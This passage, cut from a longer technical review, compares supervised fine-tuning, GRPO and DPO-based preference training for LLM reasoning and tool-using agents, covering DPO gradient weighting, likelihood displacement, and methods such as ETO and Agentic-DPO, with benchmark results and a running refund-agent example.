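| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
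| 90% GRPO-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as GRPO when it had enough attempts from the right source. Hou and colleagues say that it did better, but its lead of 0.6 points over GRPO's 43.8 is about the same as the standard error of the difference, and they trained each model only once. In a second experiment, with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO scored 42.5, so it is safest to treat the two methods as equal in both experiments.

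The best demonstrations came mostly from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning on these problems, so a developer could not have skipped that step. Demonstrations from Qwen3-14B alone, which need no such step, recovered less than a third of GRPO's gain. The experiment shows that a model can learn through the ordinary supervised loss whatever it would learn through GRPO, provided the examples exist. Hou and colleagues do not report supervised fine-tuning on successes from the original model, which would have shown how far it can get without GRPO.

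The gap they set out to close may also be smaller than it looks. MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve tests, offers up to ten possible answers, so guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1% on it and 0.8% on a closely related test. Scores this far below chance probably mean that the model gave its answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read, so some of its apparent failure to generalise reasoning is likely a failure to generalise formatting. On the other ten tests, GRPO averages 44.7 and that supervised model averages 41.7, which reduces the gap from 8.9 points to 3.0.

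#### Imitating wrong attempts

About 98,600 of the 138,000 matched attempts ended in a wrong answer, and the model trained on them as ordinary targets. Its average score outside mathematics was higher than with training on the 39,600 correct attempts alone. Hou and colleagues suggest that a wrong attempt often contains many correct steps. The benefit does not extend to every task, since Lan and colleagues found that imitating failures lowered the WebShop score by nine points. A mathematics solution with a slip near the end may still be mostly sound, whereas an agent that buys the wrong product has taken an action it should not repeat.

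The extra attempts also made the solutions more varied. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the methods in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. When they removed the solutions that used rare methods, the trained model used those methods less often on MMLU-Pro, and its uses of them in correct answers fell from 108 to 40. Repeating a smaller set of attempts for the same amount of computation did not work as well. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repeating examples works better than adding new ones, but their model had to learn a long, unfamiliar style of reasoning from a teacher, which may take several passes. Hou and colleagues' model was mostly learning from a closely related model.

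They also offer a proof for a very simple model with one layer of attention. Each training problem has several correct methods, but each new test problem can be solved by only one of them. With supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the methods that are common in its data and fails on the rare ones. With reinforcement learning, it learns all of them equally, because every correct answer earns the same reward. The proof assumes that training uses the exact expected reward. A real GRPO run learns only from the attempts it samples, so it can miss a rare method just as a small dataset can.

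### Consequences for preference training

Hou and colleagues' best supervised models matched GRPO on tasks outside mathematics, even though their training never lowered the probability of wrong attempts, as GRPO does, and taught them to produce many of them. This is evidence against the claim that a model must train against its mistakes for its improvement to carry over to other tasks. It is not conclusive, because GRPO had used those mistakes earlier to produce the model that wrote the demonstrations.

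The replies also rely on reinforcement learning more than their titles suggest. Lin and colleagues took their chains of thought from a model trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and Ren and colleagues used demonstrations written by Qwen3-32B, which was itself trained partly with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning seems able to pass on reasoning that generalises, but it needs existing examples of that reasoning to train on.

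Few of these experiments involve agents. Navigation and Sokoban take several steps, but they have no tools, no customers and no unexpected error messages. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban demonstrations also came from successful solutions, so they gave the answer-only model no examples of recovering from a bad push. The results still suggest that a developer could try varying the shop's policy across the refund demonstrations before collecting any preference pairs. One demonstration might allow 30 days from delivery and another 14 days from the order, and the demonstrations could include reasoning in which the agent reads the policy before counting. An agent trained this way could not succeed by always using the same date.

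## What comparison with a wrong answer adds

If an agent still counts from the wrong date after a developer has varied the demonstrations, the developer may turn to preference pairs. The effect of the wrong answer in each pair depends on how DPO updates the model. Most experiments on this question test preference training directly, but they use single answers rather than agents carrying out tasks.

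### The gradient and its weight

For one pair, let $z=\beta\,[m(y_c)-m(y_r)]$ be the scaled difference between the two shifts. The loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$. The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out of the gradient. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the chosen and rejected answers. A training step of size $\eta$ then changes the parameters by

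$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,(g_c-g_r).$$

The difference $g_c-g_r$ pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor $\beta(1-\sigma(z))$ weights the pair. It starts at $\beta/2$, because $z=0$ while the policy still equals the reference model, and shrinks towards zero as training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

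The weight on a pair depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model, so the common description that it fades once the model orders the pair correctly is only roughly true. A pair that the reference model already ordered correctly starts with the full $\beta/2$. If the reference model gave the chosen answer odds of 1 to 90, then at $\beta=0.5$ the pair has lost half its weight by the time the odds reach 1 to 10, when the model still orders it incorrectly.

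The smaller $\beta$ is, the later the weight starts to fade. The weight halves when the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have risen by a factor of $3^{1/\beta}$, which is 9 for $\beta=0.5$ and about 59,000 for $\beta=0.1$. The refund agent starts at odds of 1 to 2, so its weight would halve at 4.5 to 1 with $\beta=0.5$ and at about 30,000 to 1 with $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.008$, the value Chen and Yuille use, the weight on a short action hardly changes during training. The weight falls sooner for long answers because small changes add up over many tokens.

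### Answers that share their text

Subtracting one gradient from the other matters most when the two answers overlap. The correct and mistaken tool calls share their first three tokens, so the gradients for those tokens cancel and the DPO update comes only from the date.

Suppose DPO raises the probability of the right date from 0.4 to 0.9. The mistaken call falls from 7.5% to about 1%, but the correct call rises only from 5% to 11%, because the agent still opens with the shared tokens one time in eight. If supervised fine-tuning had first raised the probability of each shared token to 0.9, the correct call would reach 66%. This is a good reason to run supervised fine-tuning before DPO. When Chen and Yuille skipped supervised fine-tuning, both models they tested scored zero on a tool-call benchmark because no program could parse their output.

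The cancellation is useful when the agent already writes well-formed calls and makes its mistake at one identifiable point, but less useful when the answers also differ in ways unrelated to the mistake. If the expert writes "9 March" and the agent writes "01/03", DPO trains the date format along with the choice of date. Chen and Yuille therefore write both actions in the same format and discard any sampled action that expresses the expert's decision in different words.

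Text that both answers share after they first differ does not cancel exactly either. If both calls end with "4 April", DPO makes those tokens more likely after the right start date and less likely after the wrong one, although they are correct in both places.

### The same first step

One could object that all this adds nothing to a demonstration. Suppose the developer takes the chosen answer from an expert and samples the rejected one from the starting model. Averaged over everything the model might write, the rejected answer's gradient is zero:

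$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

So the average first step is $\eta\,(\beta/2)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$, which is a supervised step multiplied by $\beta/2$. Chen and Yuille prove this correspondence for the logits of a single action.

For the refund agent, a single pair raises the chosen action's logit, lowers the rejected action's logit by the same amount, and leaves the other logits unchanged. Of the sampled actions, 60% use the order date, 10% do something else, and 30% match the demonstration, in which case the pair has no effect. Averaged over these cases, the change in the logits is exactly $\beta/2$ times the change from one supervised demonstration.

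Keeping only failures as rejected answers does not escape the objection. If the model succeeds with probability $P$, the same identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\mid\text{failure}\big]=-\frac{P}{1-P}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\mid\text{success}\big].$$

Lowering the model's own failures therefore amounts, on average, to raising its own successes, which rejection sampling fine-tuning does without any negatives.

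#### After the first step

The objection is correct, but it applies only at the start of training and only to randomly sampled mistakes. Suppose the developer collected the rejected actions only at the start, and the refund agent has since improved and now gives the delivery date a probability of 0.85, the order date 0.10 and everything else 0.05. The supervised push against the order date has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO still has 86% of its original push, because 60% of the stored mistakes use the order date and the weight has barely fallen. DPO can therefore reduce the probability of an old mistake much further than supervised training can in the same number of steps, but it also keeps pushing even when further reduction brings little benefit.

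Resampling the rejected actions from the current policy removes most of that difference, because that policy makes the mistake less often. When Chen and Yuille resample, they draw four actions, discard those that match the expert's decision and keep the most likely of the rest as the rejected action. If the agent uses the order date 8% of the time and gets the count right 90% of the time, at least one of the four draws uses the order date 28% of the time. Training therefore pushes against this mistake about 3.5 times as strongly as it would with a single random draw. With this selection, the first DPO step is no longer exactly parallel to the supervised step. Chen and Yuille prove that a small enough step still moves the policy towards the expert's action, provided the expert always acts the same way in that state.

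It is less clear how much of their method's success comes from the comparison. The comparison term starts with a coefficient of $\beta/2=0.004$, while the supervised term alongside it has a coefficient of 0.5. They describe the gap as an order of magnitude, though these figures suggest about two. If each action is treated as a single choice, the supervised push fades as the expert's action becomes certain, but it stays the larger of the two until that action reaches a probability of about 99%. This estimate is too simple to settle the matter, but it makes it harder to credit the gains on agent benchmarks to the comparison alone.

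Sharing parameters across outputs does not by itself remove the coincidence, because the averaging argument holds for any model. Sharing matters when the pairs are few, selected or out of date. Lowering the probability of one rejected answer then also changes the probabilities of other answers, including the chosen one.

### When negatives matter

The 2024 paper *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* varied on-policy sampling and the use of negative examples separately. Its main finding is that both matter most when the starting model rarely writes the best answers.

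The clearest tests used artificial rewards based on response length. In one task, the shortest response was best, and the starting model rarely wrote short ones. DPO did far better than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and reinforcement learning did better when its samples came from a more recent version of the model. In another task, the best response was about as long as the dataset's average, 203 tokens. The model already wrote responses like that, and neither training against worse responses nor using fresh samples made much difference. Where short responses were best, DPO on freshly sampled pairs beat both DPO on a fixed dataset and reinforcement learning, so training against worse responses and using fresh samples seem to complement each other.

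The paper's explanation is that supervised training spreads probability over all the good answers in the data, while negatives help the model concentrate on a few of them. Lowering one option's logit multiplies the probability of every other option by the same factor, so most of the freed probability goes to options that were already likely. A negative can therefore suppress a common mistake, but a rare right answer still has to come from a chosen example. If a negative lowers the probability of the refund agent's order date from 0.6 to 0.1, the probability of the right count rises from 0.3 to about 0.68. But if the right count had started at 0.02 and asking the customer for the date at 0.38, the right count would reach only 0.045 and asking the customer would reach 0.86.

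Length is very different from reasoning, and these tasks had no tools or later steps, though DPO also beat supervised fine-tuning on two ordinary chat preference datasets. For reasoning, a more relevant question is which part of a wrong answer the training should make less likely.

### Blaming the right step

A wrong solution usually contains many correct steps. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, tried to push down only the step that did the damage. They define $Q_i$ as the chance that the model reaches the right answer if it continues after step $i$. The step's advantage is the change it makes to that chance:

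$$A_i=Q_i-Q_{i-1}.$$

Suppose the refund agent has looked up the lamp and has a 30% chance of making the right decision. It then counts the days from the order date, and its chance falls to 2%. When it refuses the refund, the chance falls to zero. The count has an advantage of −0.28 and the refusal only −0.02, even though the refusal is the visible failure. DPO on whole trajectories would penalize the lookup, the count and the refusal alike.

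In most of their experiments, Setlur and colleagues estimate these chances by sampling. They take a wrong solution, have the model continue from the end of each step, and find the first step with the lowest estimated success. The rejected answer is the solution up to and including that step, and the chosen answer is a complete correct solution. They count a step as recoverable if any of five continuations would succeed. A 30% chance of success from one continuation then becomes 83%, and a 2% chance becomes 10%, which makes the decisive error easier to distinguish from slips that the model can usually repair.

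Researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Rejection sampling fine-tuning matched the results of supervised fine-tuning on twice as many problems, and training on the per-step pairs matched it on eight times as many. Ordinary DPO, which paired whole right and wrong solutions, did no better than supervised fine-tuning even after they tuned $\beta$.

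This result is among the best direct evidence for preference training on reasoning. The failure of ordinary DPO makes it more informative, because the wrong answers helped only when the pairs showed where the error was. Only about a factor of four of the eightfold gain comes from the comparison, since rejection sampling accounts for the other factor of two. The gain is also measured in problems rather than computation, and continuing every wrong solution from every step takes a lot of sampling.

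Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on suitable per-step pairs has the same best policy as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by $\exp(A_i/\beta)$. The proof assumes that the two answers in a pair are identical up to the step being compared. Most of the experiments paired a complete solution with a shortened wrong one, so the proof applies to an idealised version of them.

Per-step blame could also address a weakness of success filters. When Setlur and colleagues kept adding self-generated correct solutions to a fixed set of problems, results levelled off or got worse. They attribute this to irrelevant and incorrect steps in solutions that still reached the right answer. When they deliberately inserted more such steps, the model ended up worse than before it trained on its own solutions. Estimated success can expose a bad step only if the step makes some continuations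 fail, so it would miss an error that never affects the result, such as the wrong count on the lamp request of 16 March.

### When the preferred answer loses probability

DPO's characteristic failure is that the chosen answer can become less likely while the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give the condition for it. With $g_c$ and $g_r$ again standing for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, one small step gives

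$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\approx\eta\,\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,\big(\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r\big).$$

The chosen answer loses probability when $g_c\cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. This happens when the two answers' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is sufficiently larger. A small supervised step on the chosen answer always makes that answer more likely, because it doesn't subtract the rejected answer's gradient.

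The lost probability can go to the opposite answer, as a toy case shows. Suppose a model represents each possible answer by one number: 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". It computes a value $h$ from the prompt, and $h$ times the answer's number contributes to that answer's logit. A developer uses DPO to train the model to prefer "No" to "Never". Because "No" has the smaller number, DPO lowers $h$, which lowers the logits of both answers and raises that of "Yes". The table shows the probabilities after $h$ has fallen by 0.5. Their starting values also depend on other parts of the model.

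| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 80.0% | 63.5% |
| Never (rejected) | 15.0% | 7.2% |
| Yes (not in the pair) | 5.0% | 29.3% |

The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from about 5 to nearly 9, which lowers the loss, but the model is now almost six times as likely as before to give the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers and recorded how far the chosen word's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

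| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Some answers that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma, 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, yeah |
| Llama 3, 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, no, never |
| Llama 3, 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is harmless because the probability went to the same answer in a slightly different form. The damage came from pairs of words with nearly the same meaning. When DPO subtracts one word from the other, it removes much of their common meaning and may leave a direction largely unrelated to either word.

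In a more practical experiment, researchers tried to make two chat models better at refusing dangerous requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model itself and marked refusals as better. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama 3's refusal rate on the training requests had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on test requests. A shop that trains its agent to prefer polite refusals of late refund requests to curt ones could likewise end up with an agent that grants more late refunds.

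This complicates the earlier advice to sample pairs from the current model. Such pairs contain the model's own mistakes, but the two answers in each pair tend to be alike, especially once the model is good. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* itself reports that preferred and rejected answers both lost probability when a small model trained on one chat dataset, while preferred answers gained probability when a larger model trained on another. It attributes the difference partly to the second dataset, where the answers in a pair came from models of different ability and so differed more in content.

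#### Remedies

The most common remedy adds a supervised term on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. In the toy case with $\beta=0.1$, a supervised term of weight 0.5 limits "Yes" to about 6% and keeps "No" near 80%. But "Never" also stays at 14%, so although the term limits the damage, the model barely learns the preference from this pair.

Razin and colleagues saw something similar in the refusal experiment. Adding a supervised term prevented the fall in refusals, but removing the troublesome pairs raised refusals more. To find those pairs, they add up the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token of an answer, giving $H_c$ for the chosen answer and $H_r$ for the rejected one, and compute

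$$H_c\cdot H_r-\|H_c\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as Jian and colleagues' condition, but uses internal vectors instead of gradients. Training used only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores after adjusting for length. Most of these pairs had one refusal and one compliant answer. The number of words two answers shared was a poor guide, because what matters is how similarly the model represents them.

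Chen and Yuille's results on tool calls also support keeping a supervised term. When preference training left it out, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 72.5% for a Qwen model and from 76.5% to 62.5% for a Gemma model.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss itself. Its method, SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ for each answer by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the reference model. If a chosen answer has become half as likely as it was under the reference model, its $\beta$ doubles, which helps keep its probability from falling further.

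They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to summarise Reddit posts, using four passes through the data. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. More training therefore did not correct displacement under DPO, perhaps because the run used a $\beta$ of 0.01, at which the weight fades very slowly.

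Summary quality followed a similar course. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the untrained model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. Neither method clearly improved on the untrained model. SquaredPO's advantage here is protection against overtraining, which a developer using DPO could also have avoided by stopping after the first pass.

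### Answers and prompts outside the data

The DPO loss treats $\beta\,m(y)$ as a reward, called the *implicit reward*, which can rank any two answers by how much more likely each has become under the trained policy. If it ranked answers correctly beyond the training pairs, that would support the claim that corrections carry over to new tasks.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can minimise the DPO loss by getting the ratios between answers in the data right, whatever it does with the rest of its probability. Suppose the refund agent's training pairs compare only counting from delivery with counting from the order date, and the best ratio is 4 to 1. The agent could count from delivery 80% of the time and from the order date 20% of the time. It could also do so 8% and 2% of the time and spend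 the other 90% asking the customer irrelevant questions. Both policies have the same DPO loss, although the second gives irrelevant questions a very high implicit reward. The reinforcement learning objective from which DPO derives would distinguish them, because it scores whatever the policy produces and penalises drift from the reference model on every answer. The supervised loss also rules out the second policy, because it falls as the demonstrated action becomes more probable.

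Jian and colleagues saw a mild version of this with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They asked it for 11 × 12, sampled 500 responses, and built pairs from five likely correct answers and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely response. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the response they had left out. One arithmetic problem is weak evidence, but the result supports Chen and Yuille's practice of putting the model's most likely mistake into the pair.

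Kim and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of DPO with fresh samples, so that answers like the irrelevant questions enter the data once the policy starts to produce them. This works only for prompts that the developer trains on. Neither DPO nor supervised fine-tuning directly corrects the agent's behaviour in a new shop with new tools. That behaviour depends on how the shared parameters generalise.

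On held-out chat pairs, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* found that DPO produced a wider gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers did. Under supervised fine-tuning, the gap shrank to nearly zero. This is some evidence that a comparison teaches the model more than how to rank that particular pair, at least for prompts close to the training data. It is weak evidence that the refund agent would rank its actions correctly after the shop replaced its date tool.

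## Preference training on an agent's own failures

An agent takes many actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, so a developer training it on preference pairs has to decide whether each pair should contain whole trajectories or single actions. The experiments with both kinds of pairs test preference training directly, and several also include reinforcement learning.

### Comparing whole trajectories

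In 2024, Song and colleagues proposed exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), the best-known method for whole trajectories. It works as follows:

1. The developer runs supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories. The resulting model is both the starting agent and DPO's reference model.
2. The agent attempts every training task once, and the environment gives each attempt a reward between 0 and 1.
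3. The developer pairs each attempt with the expert's trajectory for the same task and marks the one with the higher reward as better. If the rewards are equal, the pair drops out.
4. DPO trains the agent on the pairs, using the probability of each whole trajectory.
5. The trained agent becomes the new starting agent and reference model, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

In both trajectories for the lamp request of 4 April, the agent looks up the order. In the better one it then counts 26 days and issues the refund, while in the worse one it counts 34 days and refuses.

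The table shows average rewards for Llama-2-7B-Chat, multiplied by 100. PPO is the reinforcement learning method.

| Training method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
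| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, ETO gained 12.0 points over supervised fine-tuning, while rejection sampling fine-tuning gained 1.3. Both methods use the agent's own attempts, but only ETO uses the failures, so the result supports the third premise of the argument for preference training. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B also gained 10 to 11 points from ETO on these tasks.

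The "unseen" test tasks were still fairly similar to the training tasks, though. An agent might boil water in training and have to boil lead in the test. It can't just replace "water" with "lead", because lead probably needs a hotter device, but the kind of experiment, the rooms and the commands stay the same. For the refund agent, a similar change would be a new product with its own return rules. Moving the agent to the airline would be a much bigger change.

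The size of the gain also depends on the measure. The rewards in the table include ScienceWorld's partial credit for reaching subgoals, and by that measure ETO helped more on unseen tasks than on familiar ones. By success rate, it helped more on familiar tasks, where the rate rose from 70.6% to 80.3%. On unseen tasks, the rate rose from 73.5% to 78.2%, or about 11 more tasks out of 241.

PPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on four of the five tests. Song and colleagues blame the instability of reinforcement learning, especially in ALFWorld, where the reward is only pass or fail. But a newer model of the same size, which Xi and colleagues trained with GRPO, later scored 92.0 in ALFWorld. The PPO results are therefore weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

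### Why blaming a whole trajectory is crude

Let $a_t^+$ and $s_t^+$ be the actions and states of the better trajectory, and $a_t^-$ and $s_t^-$ those of the worse one. The DPO update for the pair is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big].$$

The same weight multiplies every term, so each action gets the same supervision regardless of what it contributed to the result, as *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) points out.

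If both trajectories open with the same lookup, its two terms cancel. Once the trajectories differ, their later actions occur in different states and no longer cancel exactly. If the agent first asks the customer to confirm the order number and the expert doesn't, the agent's correct lookup comes after a harmless extra question, and the update lowers the probability of that lookup. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO assumes the agent goes wrong from the start. Expert trajectories in ScienceWorld average about 14 turns, so one early difference can lead DPO to penalise many sound actions.

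The pair also contains no better action for the state where "34 days" is on the screen. ETO trains the agent in states it reached by mistake, which ordinary demonstrations leave out, but here the pair only makes the refusal less likely. The freed probability goes mostly to whatever else the agent was already likely to do in that state, so if recounting was rare before, it will probably stay rare.

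Repeated rounds can also lower performance. In ALFWorld, only the first round of ETO helped, and the agent scored below its supervised starting point after the second and third. Song and colleagues suggest that the agent overfits because the expert trajectories never change. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* applied ETO to a different agent, which also scored below supervised fine-tuning by the third round. That paper instead attributes the drop to the penalty on sound actions. Both explanations are plausible, and neither paper distinguishes between them.

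Other researchers have found smaller gains from ETO. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, tested it with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, WebShop and a database task. The average score was 60.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 62.2 after rejection sampling fine-tuning and 63.5 after ETO. ETO's gain was larger on unseen ALFWorld tasks, where the three methods scored 73.6%, 72.6% and 77.9%, respectively. As in the original results, learning from failures helped on unseen tasks and learning from extra successes didn't, although ALFWorld's unseen tasks are mostly of familiar types.

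### Smaller units of comparison

Song and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy of comparing single actions. They followed the expert's trajectory up to some step, let the agent finish the task from there, and marked the agent's action as worse if the final reward was lower than the expert's. With ETO's usual settings, the WebShop score fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ raised it to 62.8, slightly below the score for supervised fine-tuning.

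They attribute the instability to poor estimates of each action's quality. If the agent later fails half the time for unrelated reasons, about half of its sound alternative actions will be marked as worse.

Running more completions after each action makes comparisons between actions more reliable, but the improvement is slow. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If the developer runs five completions after each, the worse action will have at least as many successes as the better one 37% of the time.

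Gao and colleagues therefore compare groups of actions. GPT-4o splits each expert trajectory into subtasks, and the agent writes an alternative of the same length from the same starting point. For the refund agent, the lookup and the count could form one group, since together they establish how long ago the lamp arrived. A group can change the chance of success more than any one of its actions, so the difference is easier to detect with few completions.

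Their full method averaged 67.3, compared with 63.5 for ETO and 63.8 for an earlier method that compares from single steps. The groups account for only part of this lead, because the full method also combines pairs at all three scales with a supervised loss and trains on short, easily distinguished groups first. Removing that ordering lowered the average by 2.5 points.

### Comparing single actions in the expert's states

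Chen and Yuille avoid these estimates by assuming that the expert's action is right. In their method, Agentic-DPO, the agent proposes four actions in the same state, and the most likely one that differs from the expert's action is paired with it. At the refund agent's counting step, the pair would usually contrast a count from 9 March with a count from 1 March.

If no valid proposal differs from the expert's action, the state yields no preference pair in that round. An agent that matches the expert 30% of the time at a given state will almost always produce a pair, while one that matches 99% of the time will produce one in only 4% of rounds. Training therefore concentrates on states where the agent and the expert still disagree. The agent makes new proposals in each of five rounds, so the pairs reflect its current behavior.

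The method also augments the demonstrations by rewriting each one in two tool-call formats, with the original tool names and with new ones. In some copies it inserts an earlier wrong call, an error message and a remark that the agent should try something else.

Chen and Yuille tested this on three benchmarks with Qwen3.5 models. StableToolBench tests tool calls, τ-bench retail tests customer service, and Mind2Web tests actions on recorded web pages. The table shows scores in per cent, averaged over three runs.

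| Training method | StableToolBench, 2B | τ-bench retail, 2B | τ-bench retail, 9B | Mind2Web, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 35.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.1 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, augmented demonstrations | 83.4 | 22.1 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 85.2 | 25.4 | 33.0 | 55.6 |
| ETO | 85.3 | 28.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 32.1 | 40.0 | – |
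| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

Agentic-DPO and GRPO are effectively tied on τ-bench at the larger size, since their standard deviations across runs were 3.5 and 2.5 points. ETO averaged 20.9%, but its results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. At the smaller size, ETO clearly beat supervised fine-tuning.

#### Where the gain came from

On StableToolBench, augmented demonstrations alone raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 57.1% to 83.4%, and the comparisons added only 7.5 points. On τ-bench, however, augmentation raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score by only 2.1 points, and the comparisons added another 17.6.

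The gain attributed to comparisons or to augmentation depends partly on which is added first. With comparisons but no augmentation, the smaller model reached 88.0% on StableToolBench. Either one alone therefore produced most of the gain there, and using both gave only slightly more.

The difference between benchmarks may arise because augmentation mostly teaches the agent to write valid calls in any format. This could be enough when a benchmark scores one action at a time, as StableToolBench probably does here, but on τ-bench the agent has to make good decisions throughout a conversation.

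The τ-bench result is weaker evidence for comparisons than it looks, because Dynamic Fine-Tuning reached 33.0% without using any wrong actions. It only gives less weight to unlikely tokens in the demonstrations. A change to the supervised loss therefore achieved more than half of Agentic-DPO's gain over ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Agentic-DPO's remaining lead of 8.4 points is substantial, but its comparison rounds also include further supervised training, whose gradient starts out much larger than that of the comparison term.

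#### Performance on unfamiliar tools and websites

Chen and Yuille also tested the smaller model on altered versions of StableToolBench. Two of the nine alterations, renaming the tools and changing the format, resembled the augmented demonstrations. The other seven did not appear in training. They included renamed arguments, irrelevant extra tools, missing descriptions and padding in the prompt.

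| Training method | Similar alterations | Held-out alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.2 | 52.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, augmented demonstrations | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| Agentic-DPO | 89.6 | 86.9 |

Agentic-DPO lost very little on the held-out alterations. It is unclear how much the comparisons contributed, because the paper reports two different scores for the model trained only on augmented demonstrations. That model scores about 61% in this test but 81.1% in the main results, which average the same nine alterations, so the comparisons added either about 26 points or about 4. The scores in the first two rows also had large standard deviations between runs, from 11 to 25 points.

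None of the alterations changes which action is right, so a good result shows that the agent can find the same tool under a new description. This is useful when a shop renames its date tool, but the agent might still not notice if the tool kept its name and started counting working days, the case where Lv and colleagues' supervised agent did so badly.

In a transfer test, a 9-billion-parameter model was trained on ToolACE, a collection of tool-use examples, and evaluated on BFCL-v3, a separate benchmark of tool calls. Users contributed the functions and requests in the benchmark's "live" part.

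| Training method | Standard part | Live part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 56.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.9 | 51.5 |
| Agentic-DPO | 84.2 | 57.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's score, by 4.6 points on the live part. Agentic-DPO avoided this loss but beat the original model by only one or two points. These results are better evidence that the method preserves existing ability than that its corrections carry over to new tools. The test also has no result for augmented demonstrations alone, so the augmentation may have prevented the loss.

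Mind2Web provides stronger evidence of transfer because its score averages tests on new tasks, websites and domains. On this benchmark, Agentic-DPO beat supervised fine-tuning on augmented demonstrations by 12.0 points and Dynamic Fine-Tuning by 8.8. But the score counts single steps in recorded sessions, so the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

#### Limits and cost

Preference training on agents depends heavily on the supervised training that comes before it. An agent that rarely produces good outputs has few useful pairs to learn from. Without supervised training first, Agentic-DPO scored 0.0% on StableToolBench. Song and colleagues had a similar result in WebShop, where an untuned Llama model scored 17.9 and ETO without supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 12.5. Rejection sampling fine-tuning raised the untuned model's score to 48.4, and adding ETO after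 that raised it to 51.2.

Agentic-DPO also has preference pairs only for states the expert visited. Chen and Yuille acknowledge this limit and recommend the method for tasks where expert trajectories cover the important decisions. The inserted mistakes help a little, but they are random legal calls rather than errors the agent would make.

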